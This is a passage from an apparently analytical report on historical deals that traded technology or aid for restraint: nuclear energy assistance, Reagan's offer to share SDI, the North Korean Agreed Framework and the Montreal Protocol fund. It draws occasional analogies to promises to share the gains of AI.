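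Among countries that sought a bomb, 4 of the 9 with nuclear energy programmes got one (44%), compared with 3 of the 8 without (38%). Moving North Korea into the group with programmes changes these rates to 50% and 29%, so they are weak evidence either way.

The three studies disagree partly because they examine different kinds of help. Help with uranium and the training of scientists give a government skills that it keeps, while a power reactor that runs on imported fuel gives it electricity that others can interrupt. The first kind of help probably makes weapons somewhat more likely in countries already tempted by them, and the second probably makes little difference overall. None of the studies finds that receiving civilian nuclear technology clearly makes a country less likely to seek a bomb. They can't show what those countries would have done without the offer, but the results cast doubt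 on the idea that energy alone persuaded countries to hold back.

### What held countries back

Miller thinks reactors have little overall effect because they make a bomb easier to build but harder to build without being caught. A country with a nuclear energy programme buys equipment abroad, employs known scientists and usually has inspectors on its sites. In 60 declassified assessments of countries seeking weapons, American intelligence underestimated the weapons programme 15% of the time when the country had a power reactor operating or under construction, and 52% of the time when it did not. The declassified assessments may not be typical of those still secret. Iraq is an example of how the difference could arise. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable Iraqi weapons programme and thought any such programme would depend on getting a foreign reactor, but Iraq acquired the means to enrich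 uranium largely unnoticed.

Countries seeking weapons were also under American sanctions in 29% of years if they had a nuclear energy programme and 9% if they did not. Sanctions could do more damage to countries with energy programmes, because most power reactors need a regular supply of enriched uranium and only a few countries make the fuel. India's CIRUS reactor ran on natural uranium, which India could supply itself. Access to an AI model that its developer runs is more like the imported fuel, because the developer can withdraw it, whereas a copy of the model's weights is more like CIRUS.

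Sweden became dependent in this way almost by accident. It set up its energy programme partly to obtain plutonium for bombs. By 1963 its engineers had decided that reactors using enriched uranium made more financial sense, but the fuel had to come from the United States, which required inspections. Washington kept the price low to encourage such choices. Miller considers this a significant reason Sweden gave up the idea of a bomb, though it was not the only one.

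Taiwan is the clearest example of how officials weighed nuclear energy against nuclear weapons. It began a weapons programme and then, in the 1970s, a nuclear energy programme. At a meeting in 1977, most officials present said Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Washington could threaten to withhold a large benefit that was close at hand. It would have had much less leverage if it had offered only a distant promise of cheap power.

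Besides threatening the fuel supply, Washington threatened to withdraw protection and aid. Miller says this threat played a key role in Taiwan, and in South Korea, which gave up its own weapons programme at about the same time. Japan had an American security guarantee, a public opposed to nuclear weapons, and a powerful nuclear industry that feared losing its imports. All of these discouraged Japan from building weapons, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Miller describes Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea as easy cases for the theory because all four were allies or friends of the United States.

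The threat to withdraw energy worked less well where the supplier had other priorities. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s and later waived them for geopolitical reasons. Sanctions gave South Africa's leaders little reason to give up their weapons programme, because the sanctions were also a response to apartheid and the leaders did not expect disarmament to end them.

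Alliances probably did the most to restrain the countries that were both able and tempted to build a bomb. Inspections and the threat of losing fuel came next, and they worked best where an alliance was also at stake. The promise of energy seems to have mattered least as a reason to agree, but it mattered more later, once countries depended on electricity that someone else could cut off.

This ranking is a judgement based on a few cases, and some scholars give more weight to the deals. The political scientist William Spaniel notes that fewer than a fifth of the states that could develop nuclear weapons have done so, and argues that agreements explain the difference. In Spaniel's account, opponents persuade a state not to build a bomb by offering concessions, which could include security, money or reactors. The Federation of American Scientists credits concerted action by the United States.

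A better test may be coming. Dalton (2026) describes pressures that are making America's relations with its allies more transactional, and examines the idea that the United States should accept friendly countries having their own nuclear weapons. If several allies started weapons programmes as American protection became less certain, even though they still had their reactors and imported fuel, it would be strong evidence that the alliances had been the main reason they hadn't done so earlier.

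## Reagan's offer to share missile defence with the Soviet Union

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research on a shield against nuclear missiles, and within three years he was offering to share it with the Soviet Union. The programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors, some of them to be based in space. The nuclear offers of earlier decades had mostly concerned peaceful technology, but Reagan was promising to share a military system that the Soviet Union feared.

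### Why a shield looked like a threat

Each superpower held back from a nuclear attack because it expected the other to destroy it in return. Even a partial shield could weaken that expectation. Suppose the Soviet Union had 5,000 warheads and an American shield stopped 80% of any attack. If the Soviet Union struck first with all of them, 1,000 would get through. But if the United States struck first and destroyed 90% of the Soviet warheads on the ground, the Soviet Union could fire back only 500, and 100 would get through. The shield might therefore tempt an American president to strike first, even though it would do little to protect America from a surprise attack.

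Reagan denied seeking a first-strike advantage, but in private guidance to officials in June 1986, printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he acknowledged that the Soviets "genuinely believe" the United States sought one. His offer to share missile defence was part of his response to that fear.

Reagan had already raised the idea with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), Reagan said that whichever side developed a workable defence would share it, though it would take years to find out whether one was possible. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists could visit American laboratories to see that nobody was building an offensive weapon. Gorbachev doubted Reagan's sincerity because the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. He would open laboratories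 only after a ban on space weapons.

Gorbachev also asked several times why Reagan would not believe him that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan replied that nobody could ask Americans to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defence. Yet he was asking the Soviet Union to rely on an American promise, and neither leader would rely on the other's word for his country's safety.

### What Reagan offered and when it would arrive

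When Reagan met Gorbachev again in Reykjavik on 11 October 1986, he offered to sign a treaty immediately. It would commit the United States to share "the benefits of strategic defense" in conjunction with the elimination of ballistic missiles, according to the American record, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). In a public address after the summit, reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, Reagan said research would come first, then tests with Soviet observers, then the elimination of both sides' offensive missiles, and only then sharing.

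The final American proposal, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, added dates. Both countries would stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited missile defences, for another ten years. Together with Reagan's account, that gives this timetable:

| Period | What both countries would give up | What would happen to the shield |
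|---|---|---|
| 1986 to 1991 | Half of their strategic weapons | The United States would continue research and testing |
| 1991 to 1996 | Their remaining ballistic missiles | Testing would continue, without deployment |
| After 1996 | Nothing further | The United States could deploy the shield and would share its benefits |

The Soviet Union would have had to give up its most powerful weapons and accept ten years of American testing before it received anything from the shield. From Moscow's point of view, every successful test would increase the danger long before any reassurance came. Reagan's term ended in January 1989, so a later president would have had to keep his promise to share the shield.

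### Milk factories as evidence

Gorbachev said he could not take Reagan's offer seriously. According to the American record, he complained that the United States would not give the Soviet Union "oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories". He said that sharing the products of high technology would be "a second American Revolution", and that it would not happen. Reagan answered that he would give up the missile defence project if he thought others would not get the benefits.

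Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) give a better-known version of the remark, with "milking machines", in *The Reykjavik File*, a guide to both governments' records of the summit. They find that the American and Soviet transcripts differ slightly in wording but do not directly contradict each other. The American transcript is a note-taker's summary of a conversation held through interpreters, so "milk factories" may not be Gorbachev's exact words either.

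Gorbachev was treating America's refusal to sell milk factories as evidence that it would not share missile defence, much as a Chinese official today might judge a promise to share AI's gains by US limits on chip exports. The strength of such evidence depends on how a government that meant to keep its promise would behave now. Suppose Gorbachev initially thought there was a 50% chance that the United States would share the shield, and that a government that would share it had a 10% chance of refusing to sell milk factories, while one that would not had a 50% chance. The refusal should then have lowered his estimate to 17%. If a government that would share the shield instead had a 40% chance of refusing, perhaps to put pressure on Moscow over its war in Afghanistan, his estimate should have fallen only to 44%.

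Selling the equipment would have raised Gorbachev's confidence in the offer by less than refusing lowered it. On the first set of figures, a sale would have raised his estimate only from 50% to 64%, because a government that did not intend to share a shield could still sell some milk factories at little risk. To be convincing, a government has to share something now that it would not want to give an enemy.

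One could reasonably reply to Gorbachev that the United States stood to gain from sharing the shield, since a less frightened Soviet Union would be less dangerous, but had no comparable reason to supply dairy equipment. It could therefore refuse to supply the equipment and still find it worthwhile to share the shield.

America's treatment of the ABM Treaty was probably better evidence, because it concerned both missile defence and a formal promise. While Reagan was offering a new treaty, his administration was arguing that the existing one allowed much more testing than a stricter reading would, although SDI still followed the stricter reading. American officials also accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk. Neither side had much reason to expect the other to interpret a sharing treaty generously.

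Even if Gorbachev had been sure that Reagan meant it, he would still have faced a commitment problem, because later presidents might not have kept the promise. If he had thought each of the next two administrations 70% likely to keep it, the chance that both would keep it would have been only 49%. Congress could also have refused to pay. Later presidents did change policy. Bill Clinton's administration ended SDI in 1993, before there was a shield to share, and George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002.

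### What American officials thought in private

The government did study how to share the shield. In May 1986, CIA director William Casey arranged for staff to join a study that the White House had ordered, according to a set of agency memos, *Sharing SDI* (1986). One of his officials wanted to send someone with enough political savvy to watch out for Casey's interests.

Two months later, national security adviser John Poindexter reported to Reagan on one proposal for joint American and Soviet control of defences in space. He explained in *Interagency Study on Sharing Strategic Defense Benefits with the Soviets* that joint control might let the Soviet Union secretly disable the system or learn how to defeat it. The study group had also drawn up criteria for judging other proposals, including that any sharing must be "consistent with U.S. technology transfer policy". When Gorbachev complained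 about that policy in Reykjavik, he could not have known that any plan for sharing already had to comply with it.

Four months after Reagan offered to sign a treaty, officials were still looking for a workable way to share the system. *Sharing the Benefits of Strategic Defense*, a February 1987 memo to Reagan from Carlucci, Poindexter's successor, described the main difficulty. Before trusting a shared system, the Soviet Union would need to check that nobody had rigged it, which would probably require access to its computer programming and controls. Soviet engineers could use that information to work out how to get missiles past the shield, so making the offer credible would also make the shield less useful. A promise to share money from AI would not have this drawback, but a promise to share the most capable models might.

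Carlucci attached instructions for a new study that would compare international control of SDI with the Baruch Plan. Reagan had made a similar comparison in Reykjavik, when he reminded Gorbachev that America had once offered to put its nuclear weapons under international control. The Soviet Union had rejected that offer too, so it was a weak argument for trusting Reagan.

The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, from the same month, show how little the president's advisers agreed on what he had promised. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the idea of sharing had "always scared the pants off some". Secretary of State George Shultz stressed that the offer was to share the benefits of SDI, "not the technology", and that eliminating ballistic missiles was a way to share those benefits with the whole world. On this reading, the United States might not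 have had to hand over any equipment. Reagan's guidance of June 1986 had offered much more, saying that either side would share the system itself once joint tests had shown that it worked.

Reagan's advisers also worried about what later presidents would do, though mainly because they wanted to protect SDI. In June 1986, Shultz wanted to know "how to lock in SDI" for later administrations. In a late 1986 memo, *Secretary Weinberger's Briefing on SDI*, Keel reported Weinberger's view that Reagan had to act in his remaining two years to protect future presidents' option to deploy a shield. Will Ball, who handled relations with Congress, warned at the February meeting that support for SDI's funding rested on "very thin margins". If Reagan's own officials feared that their successors might abandon the shield, Gorbachev had even more reason to doubt that those successors would share it.

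### Whether Reagan meant it

Reagan probably meant the offer. He included it in secret guidance as well as speeches, and at the February meeting he went further and argued for an international defence against any ballistic missile. Savranskaya and Blanton call the offer "apparently sincere".

Reagan may have sincerely wanted to share the shield, but the offer was also useful to him. He told the same meeting that he had proposed an agreement in advance so that the Soviet Union would accept SDI going ahead. He also thought international sharing would make it harder for Congress to cut the programme's funds. When Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet consent, Reagan replied, "Hell no! We would press forward."

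Savranskaya and Blanton ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer. The United States would have been under pressure to deliver. The public would have strongly supported a deal, and the American military would probably have fiercely opposed it. But Gorbachev would have had to allow the tests, and if the sharing never happened, he might have gained nothing beyond embarrassing the American government.

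Gorbachev also had little use for what Reagan was offering. He told Reagan that the Soviet Union would not build its own strategic defence and would respond to an American one differently. His scientists had already advised him that extra warheads and decoys could cheaply defeat a shield. What he told Reagan may have been partly bravado, since the CIA judged in *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI* (1987) that Moscow had little confidence that it could compete in space-based defences for at least a decade. But if Gorbachev believed his scientists, even a credible promise to share would have been worth little to him.

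### Why the summit failed

The talks in Reykjavik broke down over testing rather than sharing. Gorbachev wanted both countries to confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan would not agree. Gorbachev had asked for the laboratory limit before Reagan made his offer there. His letter of 15 September, now in the National Security Archive, requested it along with up to 15 years of strict compliance with the ABM Treaty.

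Distrust still mattered. During the overnight talks between experts, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov said the American position required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept it. He was objecting to the whole package, under which the Soviet Union would give up its missiles while America went on testing missile defences. Moscow would have had less to fear from the tests if it had been sure that America would share the system.

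The laboratory dispute may have been easier to settle than it looked. Jack Matlock, then on Reagan's staff, later argued that the limits would barely have affected research that was still at an early stage. By 30 October the Soviet leadership was discussing whether to allow tests in the air and at sites on the ground, though not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton write that this was too late, because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and remove some of his aides. The US military also opposed giving up ballistic missiles because it said this would require large increases in spending on conventional forces, and a more believable offer to share SDI would not have removed that objection.

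### The treaty that followed

In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Each country let the other's inspectors check that it was complying. Also in December 1987, according to War on the Rocks, the two leaders reached a basic formula for what became the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons.

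They did this without settling the argument about missile defence. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a later meeting shows Reagan and Gorbachev still debating SDI and the ABM Treaty. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that SDI seriously concerned Moscow but was not decisive in moving arms control forward.

The 1987 treaty required much less trust than the offer to share SDI. Each country gave up missiles that already existed and could watch the other do the same within a few years, so neither had to rely on a future president to hand over a technology that might never work. Russia Matters' *Remembering Reykjavik* (2018) appeared as Donald Trump announced plans to withdraw from the treaty. By then both countries had gone three decades without the missiles, whereas Moscow would have gained nothing from the shield if an American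 president had cancelled the sharing in 1995.

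## Reactors promised to North Korea in exchange for a freeze

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would stop producing plutonium, which it could use in bombs. In return, the United States offered heavy fuel oil every year and two light-water reactors, a common type of nuclear power plant. Oil deliveries would start within months, but the reactors had a target date of 2003.

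The deal ended a crisis that had nearly led to war. North Korea had announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had a small working reactor at Yongbyon, a partly finished plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and two much larger reactors under construction.

### Which steps came first

The text, in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), gave North Korea one month to freeze these facilities under inspection. Oil deliveries had to begin within three months. The later steps depended on a contract for the reactors, which North Korea signed in December 1995 with the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO). The United States, South Korea and Japan had founded this consortium that March. The contract's terms appear in USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995), and the two documents together set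 this order:

| Stage | What North Korea would do | What it would receive | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | Freeze its reactors and plutonium plant | First oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year | Yes, though the oil was often late |
| After the 1995 contract | Keep the freeze and accept routine inspections elsewhere | Buildings and other non-nuclear parts of the reactors | Partly |
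| "Significant portion" of the project complete | Accept full inspections, including of its past plutonium production | Key nuclear parts for the first reactor, after the inspections | No |
| Delivery of those parts begins | Send its spent fuel abroad | The rest of the first reactor | No |
| First reactor complete | Begin dismantling its old reactors | The second reactor | No |
| Second reactor complete | Finish dismantling | Nothing further | No |

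North Korea had to act first, but it could reverse the freeze. It also kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods. An American official estimated that the rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for five or six bombs at 5 kilograms each. KEDO could withhold the nuclear parts until inspectors had established how much plutonium North Korea had already made.

Critics in Washington thought the concessions came in the wrong order. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement*, written six months after the signing, warned that full inspections might be five years away. It cited the Clinton administration's estimate that dismantling would not begin for at least ten years.

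The late reward was also less generous than it sounds, because North Korea would have to repay the cost of the reactors. It would do so without interest over 20 years, starting three years after each reactor was complete. At an interest rate of 5%, those terms are equivalent to a gift of about 40% of the price.

In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. But his presidency had to end by January 2001, two years before the target date, so a successor would have to finish the work.

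### Why North Korea wanted reactors

Power stations burning coal or oil would have been cheaper and quicker to build than the reactors, and North Korea's electricity grid needed an expensive upgrade before it could use them. Lawrence (2020), in *Normalization by Other Means*, argues that North Korea wanted the reactors precisely because they were slow and costly. It faced a commitment problem, since the United States would have little reason to keep its promise of normal relations once North Korea had given up its plutonium. Money already spent on a reactor would give the other side a reason to continue, and a finished reactor would need foreign fuel and expertise for decades.

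Events in 2005 partly support this. South Korea offered to send two million kilowatts of electricity across the border, as much as both reactors would have produced, if North Korea disarmed and the reactor project ended. Chang (2006), in *The Unfinished Project*, reports that the offer helped bring North Korea back to talks, but that it kept demanding reactors. Chang, who chaired KEDO's board, attributed this to North Korea's need for energy, but the power line should have been enough if electricity was all it wanted. North Korea might also have feared that South Korea would switch the line off, and one former American negotiator told Lawrence that the reactors were simply a "shiny new toy".

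If the aim was to commit the United States, the financing undermined that aim. Congress barred the use of American money for the reactors, so South Korea and Japan paid for nearly all of the work, and the United States could abandon the project without losing an investment of its own. South Korea, which paid the most, later tried hardest to save the project. Japan fits this explanation less well, since it had agreed to pay 22% of the cost and still came to favour ending the project.

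### Oil deliveries and reactor construction

Almost all of the oil arrived, but often months late. North Korea was due 3.15 million tonnes by October 2001, and KEDO's *Annual Report* (2002) records deliveries of about 3.10 million by the end of 2001. KEDO completed the quotas for 2000 and 2001 about four months late.

The main problem was money. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), testimony from Congress's audit office, puts the cost of the first 1.9 million tonnes of fuel oil at about $222 million. At that price, a full year's supply cost about $58 million, but the United States gave KEDO only $22 million in 1996 and $25 million in 1997. When the Senate held *Senate Hearing 105-652* in the late 1990s, KEDO was $47 million in debt and North Korea was accusing Washington of breaking its commitments. American contributions then rose to $50 million in 1998 and $65 million in 1999.

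The delays may have damaged trust more than the energy supply. According to the Arms Control Association's *'Canning,' Fuel Deliveries On Track in North Korea*, the 1997 quota was two months late partly because North Korea had poor facilities for unloading and storing oil. At the end of 2001, its tanks held 296,000 tonnes, nearly eight months' supply at that year's rate of use. But the oil kept arriving late, and the State Department had called it the most tangible evidence of American commitment.

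The reactors fell much further behind. The deal allowed six months for agreeing a supply contract, but negotiations took nearly fourteen, partly because North Korea did not want reactors identified as South Korean. KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project* gives the later dates:

- August 1997: KEDO signs a contract for preliminary work, eventually worth about $93 million.
- February 2000: the main contract takes effect, at a base price of $4.18 billion.
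- September 2001: excavation for the reactor buildings begins.
- August 2002: builders pour the foundations.

Five years after the signing, KEDO had ordered work worth about 2% of the eventual price. North Korea caused some of the later delay. It withdrew about half of its 185 workers in April 2000 during a dispute over their contract terms, and KEDO's contractor brought in some 430 workers from Uzbekistan. Spending then rose quickly, and by the end of 2001 KEDO had spent $794 million on the reactors, $331 million of it that year.

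### The uranium programme and the collapse

While it kept its plutonium program frozen, North Korea was secretly working on enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment directly, but it committed North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment.

In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea about the programme and said the country had admitted to it. On 14 November, KEDO announced that it would stop oil shipments from December (Kerr 2002, *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*). According to KEDO, North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003 and restarted work at Yongbyon.

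Work on the reactors continued for most of 2003, but Chang writes that KEDO slowed it to put pressure on North Korea. In November, PBS (2003) reported that the project was about 30% finished and would take another five years, which would have made the first reactor about five years late. KEDO suspended construction that December and withdrew its last workers in January 2006. When its board ended the project on 31 May 2006, the project was 34.5% complete, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. Chang writes that KEDO and its backers had spent about $1.5 billion, while Lawrence puts the figure at nearly $2 billion. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

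KEDO's board blamed North Korea for failing to take the steps in the contract. In 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), a former KEDO staff member says the Bush administration "pushed it off a cliff". Both governments were partly to blame, because North Korea gave the administration good reason to doubt the deal, and the administration, which had disliked the reactors from the start, did little to save it.

### How much plutonium North Korea did not make

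For about eight years North Korea ran none of its plutonium reactors. Estimates of how much plutonium it would otherwise have made depend mostly on whether it would have finished the two large ones. Lawrence reports that the small reactor could make up to one bomb's worth a year, and that all three together would have made about thirty bombs' worth a year. For the small reactor alone, then, the freeze prevented at most about eight bombs' worth. If both large reactors had started up at the beginning of 1999, North Korea could have made enough plutonium for about 120 bombs by the end of 2002.

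Chang cites experts who put the amount at several tens of bombs. That seems plausible if North Korea had finished the large reactors late or run them badly, which is likely enough given how fast its economy was declining. But it might not have finished them at all.

Part of this gain outlasted the deal. After eight years without maintenance or construction, the two large reactors were ruins. Lawrence calculates that North Korea had lost more than 98% of its emerging capacity to produce plutonium, and the large reactors account for almost all of that loss. But the old fuel rods were still in the country, because the contract did not require North Korea to send them abroad until KEDO began delivering the nuclear parts, and construction was delayed. By late 2003 analysts thought that North Korea had extracted enough plutonium from the rods for at least two bombs.

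### Whether the delays doomed the deal

A long wait gives governments more time to change their minds. If there is a 10% chance each year that one of the governments turns against a deal, the deal has a 39% chance of lasting nine years, long enough for reactors to arrive in 2003, and a 23% chance of lasting fourteen years, until 2008. Yearly oil shipments carry less of this risk because the deal has to last only until the next delivery.

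The wait also gave both sides a reason to hedge. On Lawrence's reading, the late oil and unfinished reactors made North Korea doubt American intentions, so it kept another route to a bomb open through a uranium programme. American critics read the programme as proof that North Korea had planned to cheat all along. The programme's start date could help decide between these readings, but American officials put it only in the mid- or late 1990s. A start in 1995 would suggest that North Korea never meant to rely on the deal, since it had hardly had time to be disappointed, while a start in 1998, when the oil had been late and KEDO was in debt, would fit hedging better.

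Lawrence argues that such hedges can help stabilise a deal by giving both sides leverage. The argument seems right for the fuel rods, which inspectors could watch. It is much less convincing for a secret programme, which gives no leverage while it stays secret and looks like fraud once the other side finds it.

The deal could still have survived. Its collapse followed a change of president and a dispute over intelligence, neither of which was inevitable, and construction had finally gathered pace. The former KEDO official thinks a nearly complete reactor would have given Washington real leverage, because Kim Jong Il would have had to choose between electricity and his weapons programme, but concedes that nobody can know whether further construction would have slowed that programme.

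### What the oil and the reactors each achieved

The oil probably did more than the reactors to keep the freeze going. The freeze lasted through years when oil arrived but the reactors hardly advanced, and it ended within weeks of KEDO's decision to stop the oil. Work on the reactors continued for nearly a year after that, but it did not bring the freeze back.

Other factors seriously complicate this comparison. Stopping the oil also showed North Korea that Washington had turned against the whole deal, which made the reactors less likely too. Fear of an American attack may also have helped hold the freeze in place.

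It also seems unlikely that North Korea would have signed for the oil alone. Oil worth $60 million to $90 million a year was little compensation for giving up the prospect of producing enough plutonium for thirty bombs a year. North Korea asked for reactors in 1993, more than a year before the deal, and its negotiators were still saying "No reactor, no deal" in 2005. Most likely, the reactors and the better relations they represented persuaded it to sign, while the oil gave it a reason to keep complying each year.

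The promised reactors brought no visible progress on the concessions that would have been hardest to reverse. Full inspections, the removal of the fuel rods and dismantling all depended on construction progress that KEDO never made. It is therefore unknown whether North Korea would have given up its programme for good once the reactors were close to completion.

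## The ozone treaty's fund for developing countries

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut their production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since 1991, richer members have paid developing countries to switch to substitutes. Most of this money and technology arrived, unlike the reactors promised to North Korea.

The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosols and put the bubbles in insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

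### Why China and India stayed out

Under the treaty's *Article 5* (Ozone Secretariat), a developing country could delay its cuts for ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year.

China and India used small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals but expected to use much more as their people bought refrigerators. If each of their roughly two billion people had used 0.3 kilograms a year, the two countries would have needed 600,000 tonnes annually, about half of world production in the mid-1980s. They could therefore undo much of what other countries achieved. In a January 1988 cable, *Montreal Protocol on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, the U.S. Department of State asked its embassies in Beijing and New Delhi how to persuade the two countries to join the treaty.

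For developing countries, joining the 1987 treaty would have meant buying new machinery and substitutes, often from Western companies that held the patents. The treaty made general promises of help but set up no fund. Developing countries also thought its limits were unfair. At a conference in London, one delegate complained that the treaty called for them to keep their use 70% below the level of developed countries, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

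That conference created the Multilateral Fund in June 1990. India's delegate said the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries but the new text met many of their concerns. Both the Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend the new text to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

### How the fund works

The fund pays what the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* calls "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the banned chemicals. The list in the Secretariat's *Annex IV* includes new equipment, patents and royalties, retraining, and higher running costs for a limited period. Any savings are subtracted from the grant. Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on conversion, then pays $100,000 a year more for coolant but saves $50,000 a year with its new machines. If the fund covers two years of running costs,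 the factory's incremental cost is $1.1 million.

A grant goes through four steps:

1. Richer countries pay into the fund in proportion to their UN dues. At first no country paid more than 25% of the total, and the limit is now 22%.
2. A developing country works out which chemicals it uses and how it will replace them. It then proposes projects, usually with help from the World Bank or a UN agency.
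3. An executive committee with seven members from each group of countries decides which projects to fund. If it can't reach consensus, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group.
4. The agency pays for the work and reports back to the committee.

If all fourteen members vote, a proposal needs at least ten votes, including at least four from donors and four from recipients, so neither group can control the money alone.

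The fund's first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined. The London text did not name them, but China and India were the obvious candidates. UNEP had estimated that including India, China, Brazil and others would add $100 million to $120 million to the capital costs. An American law, *42 U.S.C. § 7671p* (FindLaw), authorised up to $30 million more if China and India joined. Because the fund would grow with its membership, existing recipients had less reason to worry about sharing it with two very large countries.

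The committee later agreed to multi-year plans for large producers. In 1999 India agreed to end CFC production for $82 million, according to India Environment Portal's *To fix the hole*. India would get $12 million immediately, $22 million over the next two years, and then $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. Payments depended on audits showing that production had fallen. From 2002, donors were risking only $6 million at a time, and India could expect another payment if it kept cutting production.

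The London agreement also protected recipients by making their restraint partly conditional on payment. A developing country that could not meet its limits because the promised help had not arrived could report this, and the other members would not treat it as a violator while they decided what to do.

### When the money arrived

Developing countries started receiving money years before they had to cut anything. The budgets below come from *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), a report by the treaty's expert advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The budgets cover other chemicals as well as CFCs, and some include money carried over from earlier years.

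| Period | Limit on CFCs in developing countries | Fund's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | No required cut | $240 million |
| 1994–1996 | No required cut | $510 million |
| 1997–1999 | Freeze from July 1999 | $540 million |
| 2000–2002 | Freeze continues | $476 million |
| 2003–2005 | 50% cut from 2005 | $573 million |
| 2006–2008 | 85% cut from 2007 | $470 million |
| 2009–2011 | Complete ban from 2010, with few exceptions | $490 million |

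edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* reported that the fund had disbursed about $900 million by the time the freeze began. The treaty required donors to act first, but in practice they paid as developing countries cut back, because the money went toward converting factories. A factory usually had to destroy its old equipment, so it could not easily take the grant and return to CFCs.

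This schedule greatly reduced the problem of impatience. The head of UNEP told the London conference that even if production stopped immediately, the ozone hole over Antarctica would take 80 years to close. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit 80 years away counts about 2% as much as the same benefit today. Preventing further damage would help sooner than that, but even a minister who cared only about the next five years could want a grant for a refrigerator factory.

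By late 2026 the fund had approved $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund now also pays for phasing out HCFCs, which damage ozone less than the CFCs they replaced, and for reducing the use of HFCs, which don't damage ozone but do warm the climate.

The fund has also disappointed some recipients. India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* describes an institute in Hyderabad that developed its own process for making an HFC and asked for $2.8 million. Officials deferred the project because it would create a new plant rather than replace an existing one. India could more easily get money to buy foreign technology than to develop its own, so the fund only partly met India's wish for independence.

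Donors may also be becoming less generous. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 members agreed a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, with $360 million in new money and the rest left unspent from earlier years. The expert panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The secretariat calls the budget adequate, but it is only a little over half of the panel's lower estimate. Further shortfalls would give developing countries less reason to trust the arrangement.

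### The results and a case of cheating

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the secretariat. In 2022, the treaty's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica, if countries kept to the rules. Cuts to HFCs are at a much earlier stage. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

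The best-known case of cheating involved CFC-11, which factories used to make insulating foam. In 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. The following year, researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to about their earlier level.

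Cheating went on for about five years before outsiders exposed it, but it was then corrected quickly. China had already received its payments for closing CFC plants, so the fund could no longer withhold that money. But the fund was still paying China to phase out HCFCs, and the government had its reputation to protect. The culprits appear to have been private companies seeking a cheap chemical, which made it easier for the government to act against them.

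Monitoring still has gaps. In July 2026 the fund's committee decided to support pilot projects for measuring the atmosphere, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). Four months later, the treaty's members failed to agree on how new monitoring stations should operate. They also discussed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas whose measured emissions do not match the amounts countries report.

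### Whether the money was the main reason

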